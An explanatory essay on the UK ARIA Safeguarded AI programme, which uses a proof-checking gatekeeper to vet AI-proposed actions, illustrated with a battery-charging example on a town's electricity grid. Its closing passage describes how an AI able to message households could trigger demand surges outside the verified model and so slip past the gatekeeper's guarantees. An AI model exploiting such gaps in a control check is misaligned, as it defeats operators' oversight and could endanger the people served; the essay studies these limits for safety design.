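In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set out to build a "gatekeeper" that would check the actions an AI proposed for physical systems and allow only those with a valid proof certificate. The £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began under David Dalrymple, the first author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". The original plan had three parts. Researchers would create languages for writing world models and specifications, along with software for checking proofs. AI would help experts write the models and would find actions that came with proofs. The programme would then test the result in critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid.

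An electricity grid is a good test because it combines software, physics and people. Suppose a town gets its power through two lines that can each carry 300 megawatts. The town uses between 150 and 250 megawatts, and an AI system decides when to charge a large battery there. The specification is that neither line is ever overloaded, even if the other fails.

If the AI proposes charging at 40 megawatts, the remaining line would carry at most 250 + 40 = 290 megawatts, so the gatekeeper accepts the plan. At 60 megawatts, the total could reach 310, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan.

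This proof needs three kinds of assumption. The software assumption is that the AI can charge the battery only through the gatekeeper. Engineers could prove much of this, as Moon and Varshney did for PocketFlow. The physical assumption is that a line can carry 300 megawatts. Engineers know the relevant laws and can test the line, although it can safely carry less on a hot day. The assumption about people is that the town never uses more than 250 megawatts.

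Demand could exceed the 250-megawatt limit. If every household switched on a 2-kilowatt kettle at once, demand would rise by 400 megawatts, to as much as 650, which would overload both lines together even with the battery off. No plan would pass the check if the model allowed for this. The limit assumes that households will use their kettles at different times, based on the fact that they always have.

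| What the model describes | What the proof covers | Evidence for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Every request the rules allow | The text of the rules, and tests or proofs that the supervisor enforces them |
| The framework around an AI | Every action of the permitted types | The framework's code, and a search for ways around it |
| A robot or a power line | Every outcome within the stated ranges | Known physical laws, and measurements |
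| An environment that the agent has learned | Behaviour up to a stated error | Data from the places the agent has visited |
| People | Every behaviour within an assumed range | What people have done before |

The proofs at the bottom of the table can be just as rigorous as those at the top. For the grid, the proof is a single addition. But the evidence that the world model is right gets weaker further down the table, and people also react to what the AI does.

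Suppose the AI can also send messages to the town's households. A message offering free electricity at six o'clock could make thousands of them switch on their appliances together. Records from before the AI started sending messages can't show how high demand would go. The engineers could remove the AI's ability to send messages and confirm this with a proof about its permissions. If the messages are part of its job, the gatekeeper needs an upper bound on how strongly people will respond to anything the AI might write.
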